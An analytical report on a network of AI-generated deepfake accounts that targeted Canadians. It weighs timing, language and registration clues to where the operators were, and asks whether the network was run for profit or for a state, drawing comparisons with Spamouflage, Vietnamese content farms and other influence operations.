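Steel and colleagues found that the times when the accounts were created didn't fit North American time zones either. An operator may have good reasons to publish a video at dinner time in Canada, but not to create an account then, because viewers don't see the creation time and it doesn't affect how many people watch. The timing of two different activities, publishing and creating accounts, therefore supports the same conclusion.

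Registration times provide less evidence than the network's 293 accounts suggest, because people who build fake accounts often make them in batches. *Nip the Bots in the Bud* (2024), a memo from the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, shows how large these batches can be. The think tank's researchers searched Facebook for "Denise Jones", the name of a profile they had linked to Spamouflage, and found more than 124 fake pages using that name. Nineteen were called "Denise Jones Online" followed by a five-digit number. The researchers traced many such pages to automated tools, probably including one that can assign up to 500 random names to new pages.

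If the operators of the deepfake network opened their 293 accounts in 15 sittings, the registration times are closer to 15 pieces of evidence than 293. Fifteen sittings during the Asian working day would still be hard to explain by chance. But a program could have opened the accounts while its owner was asleep, or a supplier could have opened them before the operators were involved.

### What the Chinese settings and labels show

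The evidence for China comes from a smaller group of accounts. Steel and colleagues say in their key findings that "some accounts" had Chinese-language settings or were registered in China. The number matters because five such accounts out of 293 could be leftovers from a mixed batch bought from a dealer, while a hundred would suggest that the operators or their main supplier worked in Chinese.

Raven, the Instagram account that copied Hetherington, is the clearest individual case, because Instagram labels it as based in China. At most 36 of the 293 accounts could carry such a label, since the other 257 were on TikTok.

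One source for an account's country is its profile, where the owner can type any location or leave it out. Stanford FSI's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms* describes X accounts that Meta had linked to China. Fifty-three of them claimed to be in the United States and seven in Canada. In *The Sources and Response to Scams Using AI and Fake News Websites*, Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues studied Facebook pages that advertised deepfaked political content to Canadians during the 2025 federal election. Nearly 40% of the advertisers disclosed no location.

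The other source is the platform, which can infer a country from signals such as internet addresses, a phone number's country code and the phone's regional settings. Instagram's label is inferred this way, so it is better evidence than a line in a biography. It can still be wrong if people travel, change phone numbers or use VPNs, which route a connection through another country.

China has blocked Instagram since 2014, and TikTok does not offer its app on the mainland, so someone working there would normally use a VPN or another foreign connection. The platform might then place the account in Singapore or Los Angeles. The lack of a Chinese label on most of the accounts is therefore poor evidence that the network was run from somewhere else. Where a platform does list an account as Chinese, it may be relying on a phone number or device settings more than on the connection. The label would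 then be decent evidence that somebody set up the account with a Chinese number or phone, but both can be bought.

Some language settings are stronger evidence than others. People usually set an app's menus to a language they read easily, and ordinary viewers don't see the menus, so an operator has little reason to fake the language or remember to change it. Somebody who publishes English videos about Alberta from an app with Chinese menus probably reads Chinese. That person could live in Taipei, Kuala Lumpur or Vancouver, though the timing evidence makes Vancouver unlikely. Knowing whether the menus use simplified or traditional characters would help a little, since people in mainland China, Malaysia and Singapore mostly use simplified characters and people in Taiwan use traditional ones.

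An earlier case suggests that the language setting can be a useful guide to location. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, includes a Wall Street Journal investigation of TikTok accounts that posted about American politics. Five of the accounts had their app language set to Chinese, and three of those had also posted videos recorded in China. The sample is tiny, but videos recorded in China are much stronger evidence of location than a language setting. Steel and colleagues mention no such footage among their clues to the deepfake network's origin.

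### Other explanations for the clues

The clues can mislead in several ways, but most of the possible problems affect only some of them.

| Possible problem | Posting times | Registration times | Language and country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled posting | Yes | No | No |
| Posting timed for the audience | Yes | No | No |
| Shift work | Yes | Yes | No |
| VPNs | No | No | Country only |
| Bought accounts | No | Yes | Yes |
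| Deliberate false clues | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An operator can use a scheduling tool to post a week of videos automatically. This usually hides the operator's time zone, because videos still go up overnight. Scheduling is less likely to imitate another time zone by accident, because someone in Toronto would have to set the tool to stop posting every afternoon. It also wouldn't change the registration times, because accounts are opened separately.

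A better objection is that the posts were timed for the audience, because an operator anywhere might save videos for the Canadian evening. From 6 p.m. to midnight in Toronto is 6 a.m. to noon at UTC+8, so evening posts after a quiet Canadian afternoon would look like the work of an operator in Asia who had just woken up. But the accounts should then also go quiet while Canadians sleep, and 1 to 6 a.m. in Toronto is 1 to 6 p.m. at UTC+8. If the accounts kept posting through the Asian afternoon, the operators weren't simply following their viewers' day.

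The end of daylight saving time provides another check. Clocks in Toronto were due to go back on 1 November, while China, the Philippines and Vietnam don't change theirs. A schedule tied to Toronto time would shift by an hour in UTC, while one tied to sleep in Asia would not. Steel and colleagues stopped collecting on 4 November, so they had only a few days of data from after the change. The accounts were still up a week later, so anyone who kept recording them could run the test.

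Night shifts in North America could distort both the posting times and the account creation times, since the same staff might post videos and open accounts. But nearly all of them would have had to sleep through the afternoon for three months, though one nocturnal person with good software could manage that. Shift work more often causes the opposite error, making a network run from elsewhere appear to be in North America. Many outsourcing offices in the Philippines, for example, work at night to serve North American customers.

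A VPN can disguise the country a user posts from, but the platform's own servers still record when each video appears. VPNs could therefore undermine the evidence that the network was run from China, but not the evidence that it wasn't run from North America.

If the operators bought their accounts, the registration times and countries, and perhaps the language settings, reflect the seller. FDD found more than 25,000 fake Facebook pages with names identical or similar to those of known Spamouflage accounts. None appeared to be taking part in an influence operation at the time, and several were running financial scams. The researchers thought Spamouflage had probably bought or taken over pages from the same pool. They also found a page called "Denise Jones (Houston)" that claimed to be a Texas advertising agency but posted mostly in Vietnamese. A page's location, language and current user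 can therefore each come from a different stage in its history.

The Wall Street Journal found something similar on TikTok, where two accounts had the same profile picture. One, lidakylie19712, posted obsessively about Trump, while the other, lidakylie19958, posted only about video games. One team could have used both, or a dealer could have sold them to two customers.

This objection applies less to posting times, because they come from whoever is using the accounts now. They are poor evidence of the customer's location only if the seller also does the posting. A customer in Calgary could pay an Asian company for accounts, videos and daily posting, and every clue would then point to the company. The network would still have been run from Asia, but for a sponsor in another country.

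**Deliberate false clues.** The Chinese settings are the only evidence for a particular country, and they are easy to fake. Anyone can switch an app to Chinese in a few seconds or buy an account registered in China. Hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics planted traces in their code that pointed to North Korea, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. The daily pattern would have been much harder to fake, because the operators would have had to post during Asian hours from August to November and open or buy accounts that matched. Someone trying to frame China would probably also want people to notice, and a menu setting on a few accounts is easy to miss.

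Researchers usually want more evidence than working hours before naming anyone. FDD linked the original Denise Jones profile to Spamouflage with high confidence partly because it posted mainly during the Chinese working day. The profile also shared material almost exclusively from accounts associated with Spamouflage and posted in Chinese to promote China. Steel and colleagues report no comparable link to a known operation, so they have good reason to name only a region and a possible country.

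### "Almost certainly", "likely" and "possibly"

Three descriptions of the network's location have circulated, and they don't mean the same thing:

- **Steel and colleagues:** almost certainly run from outside North America, with activity that drops during the night in East and Southeast Asia.
- **CityNews' *Network of deepfake videos spreading 'politically divisive' falsehoods in Canada* (2026):** likely based outside Canada.
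- **Serapio, for CTV News:** outside North America, possibly in east or south Asia.

Intelligence agencies attach numbers to words like these so that readers don't have to guess what they mean. Under the American standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, "almost certain" means 95 to 99% and "likely" means 55 to 80%. British analysts also start "almost certain" at about 95%. Canada's scale seems to be a little looser. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber Threats to Canada's Democratic Process* (2025) puts "very unlikely" at roughly 10 to 30%, which is higher than many readers would expect. If the scale is symmetrical, "very likely" means about 70 to 90% and "almost certain" means above 90%.

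The key findings of *Stolen Faces* give no percentage for "almost certainly". If the phrase has its usual intelligence meaning, it leaves about a one-in-twenty chance, or less, that the operators were in North America. The research group doesn't routinely use such confident language. Ross and colleagues called the evidence on the origin of the Alberta secession channels inconclusive.

Probability is also different from confidence, which describes the quality of the evidence behind a judgment. A researcher can think something is 95% likely on thin evidence, but would then quickly change their mind if login records contradicted it. FDD's "high confidence" about Denise Jones describes its evidence, so it can't be converted into a percentage.

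CityNews reported that the network was "likely" run from "outside Canada", a weaker claim than Steel and colleagues' finding that it was "almost certainly" run from "outside North America". Anywhere outside North America is also outside Canada, so their finding means the network was almost certainly run from outside Canada, not just likely. CityNews' wording also leaves the United States as a possible base, which matters because the videos were about a trade war with the United States.

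"South Asia" in Serapio's article is probably a mistake for "Southeast Asia". South Asia normally means India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and their neighbours, which are two to three hours behind China. The time evidence doesn't exclude them completely, since a quiet period from 1 to 6 a.m. in Beijing would run from 11 p.m. to 4 a.m. in Dhaka. But the timing fits countries further east better, and Steel and colleagues don't name any South Asian country.

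It seems almost certain that the people running the accounts were outside North America. That would be wrong only if they were an unusual group who worked at night, or if the researchers made separate errors in the posting times and the registration times. The operators were very likely in East or Southeast Asia, because the nightly drop in activity fits that region and fits Europe badly. China is the most likely country, since the accounts' language settings and country labels agree with each other and with the time zone. That conclusion is much less certain, because one Chinese account dealer could have produced both the settings and the labels for operators in Vietnam, Malaysia or the Philippines.

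## Was it run for money?

Steel and colleagues could see no way for the network to make money, which is an obvious problem for the commercial explanation. The operators were probably in East or Southeast Asia, but that is compatible with almost any motive, including profit.

The difficulty is smaller than it sounds, because much online income is invisible to outsiders. Anyone can see a shop link, a discount code or a request for donations on a profile, but only TikTok and the account's owner know what TikTok pays the account. The sale of an account may also leave no public record.

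### Income that is hard to see

Indicator's *Crying girls will make you rich* examines more than half a dozen large campaigns in which marketers made ads look like ordinary people's posts. The campaigns drew over 2 billion views in about a year, mostly on TikTok, and often broke TikTok's rules on paid promotion.

The deepfake videos could have worked the same way, with a product mentioned in passing between two claims about tariffs. But an ad has to name or show its product eventually. Steel and colleagues studied the scripts closely enough to estimate how many a machine had written, so they would probably have noticed a brand or an app that kept coming up.

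A client's fee would be harder to detect. A marketing firm could charge a client per video or per thousand views, and the videos would look the same as videos it made for itself. The operators would then be working for money even if their client had a political aim. A firm could also make videos to show potential customers what its software can do.

### What TikTok pays for

TikTok pays creators directly through its Creator Rewards Program. The amount depends on a video's qualified views, originality, play duration, search value and audience engagement, according to Make Influence's *TikTok's Creator Rewards Program* (2026). Videos must be longer than a minute. Under an earlier version of the programme, a view had to last at least five seconds to qualify, according to terms reproduced in *TikTok creator fund*, a guide by the marketing agency Embryo.

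Backstage's *6 Ways to Cash in With TikTok’s Creator Rewards Program* lists the conditions for joining. The network met few of them:

| | TikTok's rule | The deepfake network |
|---|---|---|
| Followers | At least 10,000 | Under 240 per TikTok account on average |
| Views | At least 100,000 in the previous 30 days | About 70,500 per TikTok account in 90 days |
| Country | Creator lives in one of a few countries, including the US, UK, Japan and Brazil | Operators almost certainly outside North America |
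| Length | Over one minute | 200 seconds for Raven's reel, on Instagram |
| Originality | Original work, or new ideas added to existing material | Stolen footage with new scripts |
| Identity | Real name and date of birth | Unknown |

The follower rule is the biggest obstacle. The 257 TikTok accounts averaged only about 119 known Canadian and American followers each. They had fewer than about 61,000 followers in total, so at most six could have reached the required 10,000, and at least 251 were ineligible when Steel and colleagues stopped collecting data.

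The accounts weren't on course to qualify soon, either. They gained roughly one follower for every 300 to 600 plays, so an account would need between 3 and 6 million plays to reach 10,000 followers. If it posted about two videos every three days and each got an average number of plays, that would take roughly 20 months to three and a half years. A very popular video could shorten that time considerably, but even after the ultimatum story, the network had very few followers.

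The country rule is easier to evade. *TikTok polarization industry* (2026), an investigation by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, quotes a person who ran several accounts and advised creators in excluded countries to set up their accounts in the US region. The operators of the deepfake network could have done the same. An account registered in China would not have qualified, so any TikTok accounts they registered there would be weak evidence that they did not plan to do this.

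Canada appears to be excluded. In *Canadian TikTok Creators Deserve to Be Paid!*, Walker complains of earning nothing from over 50 million views in a year and estimates that an American would have received $20,000 to $50,000 or more. But the rule concerns where the creator lives, so someone with an account that TikTok believed to be American could still make videos for Canadians.

Walker's estimate works out to $0.40 to $1 per thousand views. At those rates, the network's 18 million TikTok plays would have been worth about $7,000 to $18,000 over three months if every account had been eligible. Embryo mentions reported rates of $4 to $8 per thousand, which would bring the total to between $72,000 and $145,000 if every play had also qualified. The possible income was enough to tempt someone with cheap software, but almost none of the accounts could have collected it.

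The length of the script may explain Raven's looped reel more simply than TikTok's length rule does. At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, a 500-word script takes 200 seconds, and the operators needed a moving face for all of it. The original 21 seconds were too short to earn anything under TikTok's rule, but Raven was on Instagram, where that rule doesn't apply, and 61 seconds would have been enough on TikTok. Still, the operators may have made videos for both platforms in the same way, and a longer video can also earn more if people keep watching.

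The stolen footage breaks the originality rule, but we can infer little from this about what the operators intended. People who steal faces may also expect to get away with claiming payment for the videos, especially when TikTok so rarely labelled them as AI-generated.

Instagram pays creators under separate schemes, so TikTok's follower threshold doesn't rule out payments on Instagram. The 36 Instagram accounts averaged about 110,000 plays each, more than the TikTok accounts did. But they had only 18% of the network's plays, and it would be odd to put 257 accounts on TikTok if the money came from Instagram.

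### Account farming

An operator can also profit from the accounts themselves through account farming, which means building up accounts with followers to sell, rent or reuse later. The videos would then raise an account's price, and the account would not need to earn anything in the meantime. This would explain why Steel and colleagues saw a lot of activity and no income.

Maldita.es documented how it works on TikTok. The investigators found 550 accounts that had posted more than 5,800 AI-generated videos of protests, supposedly in 18 countries, and drawn over 89 million views. They contacted a person behind at least three of the accounts, who described the method:

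1. Create several accounts with temporary email addresses.
2. Follow the news to find a country or cause that people are talking about.
3. Generate large numbers of emotional videos about it, using more temporary addresses to get around the limits on free AI tools.
4. Once an account has 10,000 followers, collect payments from TikTok or sell the account.

The person estimated that TikTok could bring in $1,000 to $1,500 a month. Toptal, a marketplace for freelancers, gives a lower estimate of $50 to $500 a month for creators with 10,000 to 100,000 followers. More than 60 of the 550 protest accounts had over 10,000 followers, and some advertised that they were for sale.

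These accounts resemble the deepfake network. Both networks had posted about 11 videos per account, used divisive news, and contradicted themselves. During Chile's 2025 presidential election, one of the protest accounts supported both candidates within hours, much as the account with Jikh's face took both sides on Canada's prospects. Someone farming followers has no reason to avoid contradictions, because supporters of either side can add to the follower count.

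The deepfake network focused mainly on Canada for three months, whereas the protest accounts moved from country to country with the news, and some had posted videos of babies before they turned to politics. This difference doesn't rule out a profit motive, because the trade war remained in the news throughout, and an audience of Canadians might be worth more to a buyer who wanted to reach Canadians. Maldita.es warns that accounts devoted to one cause can attract an audience with similar political views, which their owners can then sell.

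The lack of followers is harder to explain. The person Maldita.es interviewed said an account could gain 50,000 followers in three or four days on a strong trend, nearly as many as the deepfake network's 257 TikTok accounts could have had in total. Many of the protest accounts asked viewers to follow them, and some profiles asked for help reaching 10,000. Accounts built for sale would benefit from similar appeals.

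### What the accounts were worth

An account with few followers is worth very little. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), a study for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, compared prices across three markets for fake accounts. A TikTok account cost about 7.2 euro cents on average and an Instagram account 0.8 cents. At those prices, someone could have bought 257 TikTok accounts and 36 Instagram accounts for less than €19.

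A plain fake account is therefore cheap, and nobody would make 3,201 videos to sell 293 accounts for a total of €19. Any profit has to come from what the operator adds, such as followers, a posting history or permission to run ads. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that accounts ready for advertising cost much more than ordinary ones. But even at a hypothetical and probably generous price of €10 per account, the whole deepfake network would have sold for under €3,000, or less than €1 per video, which could be worthwhile only if software did nearly all the work.

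Account farmers can expect most of their fake accounts to survive for a while. In their autumn 2025 experiment, the researchers bought likes, comments and other engagement, identified the fake accounts that delivered them, and checked those accounts five weeks later. TikTok had removed 4% and Instagram 22%. The researchers also automated account creation on both platforms, and TikTok didn't even require a CAPTCHA. It was therefore fairly normal for all 293 deepfake accounts to survive until 11 November, and this doesn't suggest unusual skill or protection.

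Sellers in this market can make real money, though not all of them get rich. The study estimates that one Russia-based supplier of fake engagement received about $265,000 between November 2023 and November 2025. Customers used the bots mainly to promote cryptocurrency scams, commercial products and other non-political material, but a growing minority of the activity was political. Other buyers can be more political, since accounts from the Bangladeshi seller that Fulde-Hardy traced ended up in Spamouflage.

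Account farming is usually easier to recognise once an account is sold. The new owner may rename it, delete the old videos or start posting about something else, and if dozens of accounts do this in the same week, a bulk sale is a likely reason. The seller may also have listed them on a marketplace such as FameSwap, where Maldita.es found AI-generated tarot accounts for sale. The commercial explanation would be much stronger if the network's accounts had switched from posting about Carney to posting about cryptocurrency.

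TikTok's removals, which CTV News reported on 13 November, largely ended the chance to see this. Even the oldest videos had been up for only 14 weeks, and many accounts had joined much later, so someone growing the accounts for sale might not yet have been ready to sell them. Any of the 36 Instagram accounts that remain online could still provide this evidence.

### Earlier networks aimed at Canadians

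The network of 340 Facebook pages, run mostly from Vietnam, had a much clearer business model. Lavigne and colleagues found that its invented stories about politics, celebrities and sport sent readers to fake news websites, where Google's advertising systems and other automated exchanges placed ads. Canadian companies and public bodies paid for some of these ads without knowing where they would appear.

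The network was also far bigger. It had published 355,296 posts since the start of 2025, and on 4 May 2026 alone it published 3,919, more than the deepfake network published in three months. The median page had 11,000 followers. Lavigne and colleagues checked the stories in 5,894 posts from pages about Canadian news and found that 54% were false or unsupported. The operators typically took a real topic and added an invented quotation or statistic.

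Vietnamese companies have since turned up in similar investigations. Downes (2026), in *Vietnamese firm targets Canadians with fake AI news for profit*, quotes an investigation by the public broadcasters CBC and Radio-Canada into a company called HTV. HTV's staff posted AI-generated material on Facebook with links to the company's websites, which showed ads for fungus medication, the Bank of Montreal and tourism in Nova Scotia. Lead Stories' *Good Morning Vietspam* (2026) describes a Belgian and Dutch investigation that found more than 750 Facebook pages posting AI-generated stories.

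In Quebec, the false stories were about celebrities. Niquet (2026), in *Célébrités québécoises*, quotes Radio-Canada's finding that more than 60 Facebook pages, almost all run from Vietnam, published hundreds of AI-generated articles and images a day. The pages had names such as Regard sur les stars and Québec Buzz VIP. Radio-Canada's journalists found them by starting from pages that the celebrities had mentioned in their own posts. Niquet likened them to a Quebec gossip magazine outsourced to Vietnam, but with false stories. Their volume and subject matter suggest that they were in the same advertising business as the other Facebook pages.

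Like all these operators, the people behind the deepfakes worked from abroad and used Canadian subjects to attract Canadian readers. The ultimatum story also added a fabricated development to a real dispute, as the Facebook stories did. But the Facebook pages led readers to websites with ads, and Steel and colleagues saw nothing comparable in the deepfake network. A business that copied the content would presumably have copied the way the pages made money too, unless it had another way of getting paid.

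The 20 YouTube channels that promoted Alberta's secession are a closer comparison, because their purpose was unclear at first. Ross and colleagues searched by title and picked out 35 channels with titles nearly identical to Canadian Reporter's. They then removed those that were real, plausibly real or not focused on secession, which left 20 channels with nearly 40 million views.

They then transcribed 4,474 videos, divided them into 72,942 one-minute segments, and used language models to classify each segment. In videos that mentioned Alberta, 65% of the segments presented the province as a victim of unfair treatment, compared with 40% on genuine separatist channels. About 7% were favourable to joining the United States, compared with 0.6% on the genuine channels.

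Ross and colleagues thought this exaggeration made political influence a plausible aim, and they flagged the channels as a potential covert influence operation. They also noted that secession might simply be an easy way to attract viewers. Some channels had deleted their videos and switched to unrelated subjects such as true crime, and others were old accounts that had carried very different material. The researchers explained that operators often buy old accounts because platforms tend to trust them more than new ones.

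CBC later found evidence of a commercial motive. Pixel Envy's *Dutch YouTubers Behind Alberta Separatist Videos, Finds CBC News* quotes CBC's report that a digital trail linked three people in the Netherlands to accounts that had hired actors for the channels. Two of them had taken the same online course on earning passive income from "faceless" YouTube channels.

Voice actors helped CBC find the people behind the videos. In an interview with BTPM (2026), a public broadcaster in western New York, CBC's Eric Szeto described a Calgary voice actor who had recorded a script about separatism as an audition. The actor heard nothing back, but the recording appeared on YouTube. When CBC got in touch, the actor said the people hiring were from the Netherlands, and shared contacts and scripts.

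The course and the hired actors make profit the most likely motive for the Alberta channels, but they don't prove it. Dutch News' *Dutch trio behind wave of fake Canadian propaganda videos* (2026) is wrong to say that the MEO researchers found a profit motive, since their April report left the question open. The videos were more extreme than those of real separatists. This had looked like evidence of a campaign, but the people who made them were probably just trying to get clicks.

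| | Accounts | Audience | Likely source of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook news pages | 340 | Median of 11,000 followers | Ads on linked websites |
| Alberta YouTube channels | 20 | About 2 million views per channel | Probably payments from YouTube |
| TikTok protest accounts | 550 | Over 60 accounts with more than 10,000 followers | TikTok payments and account sales |
| Deepfake network | 293 | About 75,000 plays per account | None visible |

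The table also shows a difference in strategy. The Alberta channels each had an audience large enough to earn money, and the Facebook pages had enough followers to send readers to websites. The deepfake operators spread their plays across hundreds of small accounts, which makes it harder to qualify for TikTok's payments but limits the damage if TikTok removes some of the accounts.

### How likely is a commercial motive?

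Earlier cases give good reason to take money seriously as a motive. When investigators have identified who ran foreign pages and channels that exploited Canadian politics, they have repeatedly found people trying to make a living. But this record partly reflects which cases are easiest to solve. Ads, websites and hired actors all leave evidence, so investigators are more likely to identify a commercial operator than a careful political one.

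The network's expansion is hard to explain if its operators depended on TikTok's payments. They kept adding accounts while nearly all the existing ones were far too small to earn anything from the programme. Someone waiting for that income would normally try to get a few accounts over the threshold before adding another 150. The operators might still have expanded if the videos cost almost nothing to make and they hoped one account in a hundred would become popular, which is how many content farms work.

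TikTok's payments were therefore almost certainly not a significant source of income up to 4 November, though the operators may have hoped to qualify later. Account farming fits the contradictions, the sensational stories and the lack of visible income, but it fits the low follower counts badly, and nobody has reported any of the accounts being sold or changing subject. A paying client would explain the rapid growth better, because the operators could have earned money from every video even if nobody followed the accounts, but there is no direct evidence of a client either.

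Money is a credible motive, and probably likelier than the absence of ads suggests. The operators would most plausibly have expected to get it from a client or from using the accounts later. If a client was paying, though, money would explain only why the operators took the job, and the client might have chosen Canada and the trade war.

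## Was it run for a government?

The published evidence doesn't connect the network to the Chinese government. It doesn't prove that the operators were in China either, because the Chinese settings and registrations that Steel and colleagues found on some accounts could have come from an account dealer. Even if every operator worked in China, that wouldn't show that the state sponsored them, since plenty of people there sell marketing services, run content farms or experiment with video software without instructions from the state.

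Investigators had much more evidence than a time zone and a menu setting when they linked other covert campaigns, including several aimed at Canadians, to governments. They relied on accounts reused from earlier campaigns, messages that consistently served one government's interests, or records of who paid.

### Spamouflage and the members of Parliament

In August 2023 automated accounts began commenting on the Facebook and X pages of Canadian members of Parliament. The campaign grew over the September long weekend and left thousands of comments in English and French, according to *Rapid Response Mechanism Canada detects Spamouflage campaign targeting Members of Parliament* (2023), from Global Affairs Canada, the country's foreign ministry. The ministry's Rapid Response Mechanism (RRM Canada) watches for foreign disinformation. Its fuller account, *Probable PRC “Spamouflage” campaign targets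 dozens of Canadian Members of Parliament*, describes targets from across the political spectrum, including the prime minister, the leader of the opposition and several cabinet ministers.

The accounts flooded replies with claims that politicians were corrupt, racist or having affairs, and some posts attacked their families. The Strategist's *CCP using information operations to harass Canadian politicians* notes phrasing that suggested the posts were written by non-native English speakers or translated automatically.

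The accounts also spread deepfake videos of a Mandarin-speaking commentator in Canada who had criticised the Chinese government. In the videos, the commentator seemed to accuse Canadian politicians of crimes and misconduct. Spamouflage had faked a real online personality in Canada three years before the Raven account copied Ashley Hetherington. RRM Canada knew of no earlier Spamouflage campaign that used deepfakes, according to a document released by the Foreign Interference Commission, a Canadian public inquiry.

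The two sets of deepfakes had different uses, though. RRM Canada thought the 2023 operators wanted to discredit the commentator and provoke Canadian authorities into investigating him. Whoever copied Hetherington and Andrei Jikh showed no interest in who they were and only needed a talking face.

RRM Canada blamed Beijing again for a larger campaign that began on 31 August 2024 and reused the same commentator's face. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada targeted in a new Chinese transnational repression campaign linked to ‘Spamouflage’* expresses high confidence that China was responsible and explains why. The argument has two parts. RRM Canada first had to show that the campaign belonged to Spamouflage, and it used research guides from Microsoft, Graphika and the security company Mandiant to do so. The most useful clues were:

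- accounts that had earlier taken part in Spamouflage campaigns against the Dalai Lama and candidates in the 2024 US elections
- tactics identical to those of the 2023 campaign
- Chinese characters accidentally left in posts
- the same text repeated across hundreds of posts
- profile pictures of people who are well known in China, including a Belarusian model working in Zhejiang province

To connect Spamouflage to the Chinese state, RRM Canada then cited Meta, which had announced in August 2023 that it had found links to "individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement". WQCS (2023), a Florida public radio station, reported that Meta published few details of how it knew this, beyond saying that it bases such judgments on technical signals and behaviour. But Meta can see login records that outsiders can't, and it described operators spread across China who appeared to receive their internet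 access and their instructions on content from a central source. The commission's copy of the *October 23 Statement on Spamouflage* mentions that a partner, whose name is missing from the released text, also helped Canada corroborate the link to the Chinese government in the 2023 case.

Steel and colleagues report some Chinese traces but nothing like the reused accounts. If even a dozen of the 293 accounts had previously attacked the Dalai Lama, the case for a government sponsor would be far stronger.

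In 2023, a spokesperson for China's embassy rejected Canada's accusation, calling Canada "a downright liar" and saying that Beijing had never meddled in another nation's affairs. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, published the statement and called it false. The foreign ministry in Beijing also rejected the allegations (Taipei Times, 2023). These denials are weak evidence either way, because a government would deny a covert campaign whether or not it had run one. They also concern Spamouflage, not the deepfake network, which Steel and colleagues have not accused Beijing of running.

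### An operation that few people saw

Spamouflage has usually been large and unpopular. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Meta removed 7,704 Facebook accounts and 954 pages in 2023. The pages had about 560,000 followers, but Meta thought the operators had probably acquired the pages from spammers, along with fake followers in Vietnam, Bangladesh and Brazil. The posts were mainly in Chinese and English, and hardly any of the followers lived in the countries the operators wanted to reach.

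The 2024–25 campaign against Canadians did little better. It produced 100 to 200 posts a day, close to the deepfake network's peak of 108, but nearly all its posts on X had 30 views or fewer, while the deepfake network averaged about 6,900 plays per video. Most of the deepfake network's TikTok followers were registered in Canada or the United States, which suggests that it attracted them with its videos rather than buying them in bulk.

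This difference is real, but it may have more to do with the format than with the sponsor. In Canada, Spamouflage replied to politicians' posts from accounts with no followers, where almost nobody would look, whereas TikTok shows videos to people who don't follow the account that posted them. DFRLab's *China-linked Spamouflage targets Tibetan parliament-in-exile elections* (2026) found the same trouble in a more recent campaign. Posts meant to divide Tibetan exiles got virtually no organic engagement, and the report suggested that the operators' use of ordinary Facebook profiles might be why. If the same people had switched to talking-head videos on TikTok, they might have reached a much larger audience without becoming more skilled at politics.

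### A thousand accounts against American tariffs

The closest match in subject is a network that Graphika found on X in 2025. Its *Tariff Tirade* describes at least 1,070 accounts that attacked Trump's tariffs and praised countries for resisting them. Many posed unconvincingly as Americans. Some gave their location as "CaliforniaCaliforniaCalifornia", and nearly all had display names with no space between the first name and surname.

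The accounts were plainly working together. On 15 April 2025, a group of them linked to the same *Le Monde* article 87 times in 19 minutes. Between 15 and 18 April, 96.7% of the accounts used at least one of the same eight hashtags, and then the hashtags almost disappeared.

Some of the accounts focused on Canada. They called the tariffs a betrayal that would raise prices for Americans and Canadians, and shared news of protests in Vancouver and Ottawa under the hashtag #HandsOffCanadian. Others praised Britain's response to the tariffs or urged Japan to stand up to Washington.

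Graphika judged that the operators were "very likely aligned with the interests of China", which means a probability of 80 to 95% on its scale. It could not attribute the accounts to a known operation or a specific actor. A state agency, a contractor or a patriotic volunteer could all serve those interests, so Graphika's judgment is a much weaker claim than saying that the Chinese government ran the accounts.

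Graphika based this judgment on what the accounts posted, including their criticism of the tariffs, and on similarities to earlier operations attributed to Chinese state actors. The posts about subjects other than trade help distinguish the accounts from ordinary critics of Trump. Some criticised American troops in Japan. Others promoted visa-free travel to China, which a Canadian angry about tariffs would have no obvious reason to do.

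Like the deepfake network, the accounts also stole from real people. They copied biographies from LinkedIn and posts from other X users, and the results were often nonsense. One account replied to a post about a tulip fair in Japan with a comment on the US Constitution. Careless automation can exist alongside a political aim, so the deepfake network's odd video about real estate doesn't rule one out.

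### The missing pro-Beijing line

A consistent message in Beijing's favour would be the best evidence of a Chinese political purpose that the videos themselves could provide. Such a message is equally easy to see in *Tariff Tirade* and in FDD's *Chinese Online Influence Operation Spreads Anti-American Conspiracy Claims* (2026), which describes more than 330 accounts that the think tank considers likely connected to China. Those accounts blamed Trump for the fentanyl crisis, accused the United States of manipulating an election in Honduras, and called Japan's prime minister a corrupt militarist. The claims have little in common except that Beijing would benefit if people believed them.

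Steel and colleagues mention no such theme in their main findings. Some of the deepfakes attacked Trump, which would suit Beijing, but others attacked Carney's government or supported Alberta separatism. The reel in which Jikh seemed to describe a Canadian future beyond the United States would also suit Beijing, but it would suit many Canadians too, including the prime minister.

How much the lack of a visible pro-Beijing message counts against Chinese sponsorship depends on how often Chinese operations include one. Suppose, for illustration, that someone initially puts the chance that China sponsored the network at 25%. If 70% of Chinese operations and 2% of other networks carry such a message, its absence lowers the chance to about 9%. If 40% of Chinese operations do, the chance falls only to about 17%.

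The lower figure of 40% may be closer to recent practice. In late October 2026, while the deepfake network was growing fastest, Graphika found Spamouflage accounts posing as American voters. The accounts posted divisive material about US politics, social issues and the midterms, according to Associated Press' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as U.S. voters on X* (2026). An operator posing as an American voter has good reason not to mention Chinese tourism.

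About 16% of the deepfake network's videos, or roughly 510, were not about Canada, and these might reveal a hidden political preference. If many of them were about Taiwan, Japan or the South China Sea, they would supply the missing pro-Beijing message. If they were about the US midterms and house prices, the political case for China would remain weak. Checking the scripts about Canada finding new trading partners would also help, because a pro-Beijing writer would probably recommend China more often than Europe.

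### Accounts from Bangladesh, clients in China

Investigators can name the wrong sponsor even when they have good evidence of where an operation is located. In April 2026 Graphika found 68 accounts and channels on six platforms sharing an AI-generated video called "VENOM: The Blackmail Symbiote". It showed Trump possessed by an alien in the form of Jeffrey Epstein and implied that he had started the Iran war to distract people from the Epstein files. Fulde-Hardy attributed the accounts to Spamouflage with high confidence.

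Three of the 23 Facebook accounts still had a cover picture advertising Salva Store, the account seller. That led Graphika to the seller's promotional videos on YouTube. An early one had a Bengali voiceover, and in another the seller used an account in Dhaka to show how to find a Facebook account's primary location.

The accounts, the video and the campaign came from at least three sources. An Instagram account that specialises in AI-generated clips posted the video first, and a Chinese military blogger then shared it on Weibo, a Chinese social network. The seller's location explained only where some of the accounts had come from. Anyone who relied on the accounts' place of origin might have concluded that Bangladeshis were attacking Trump.

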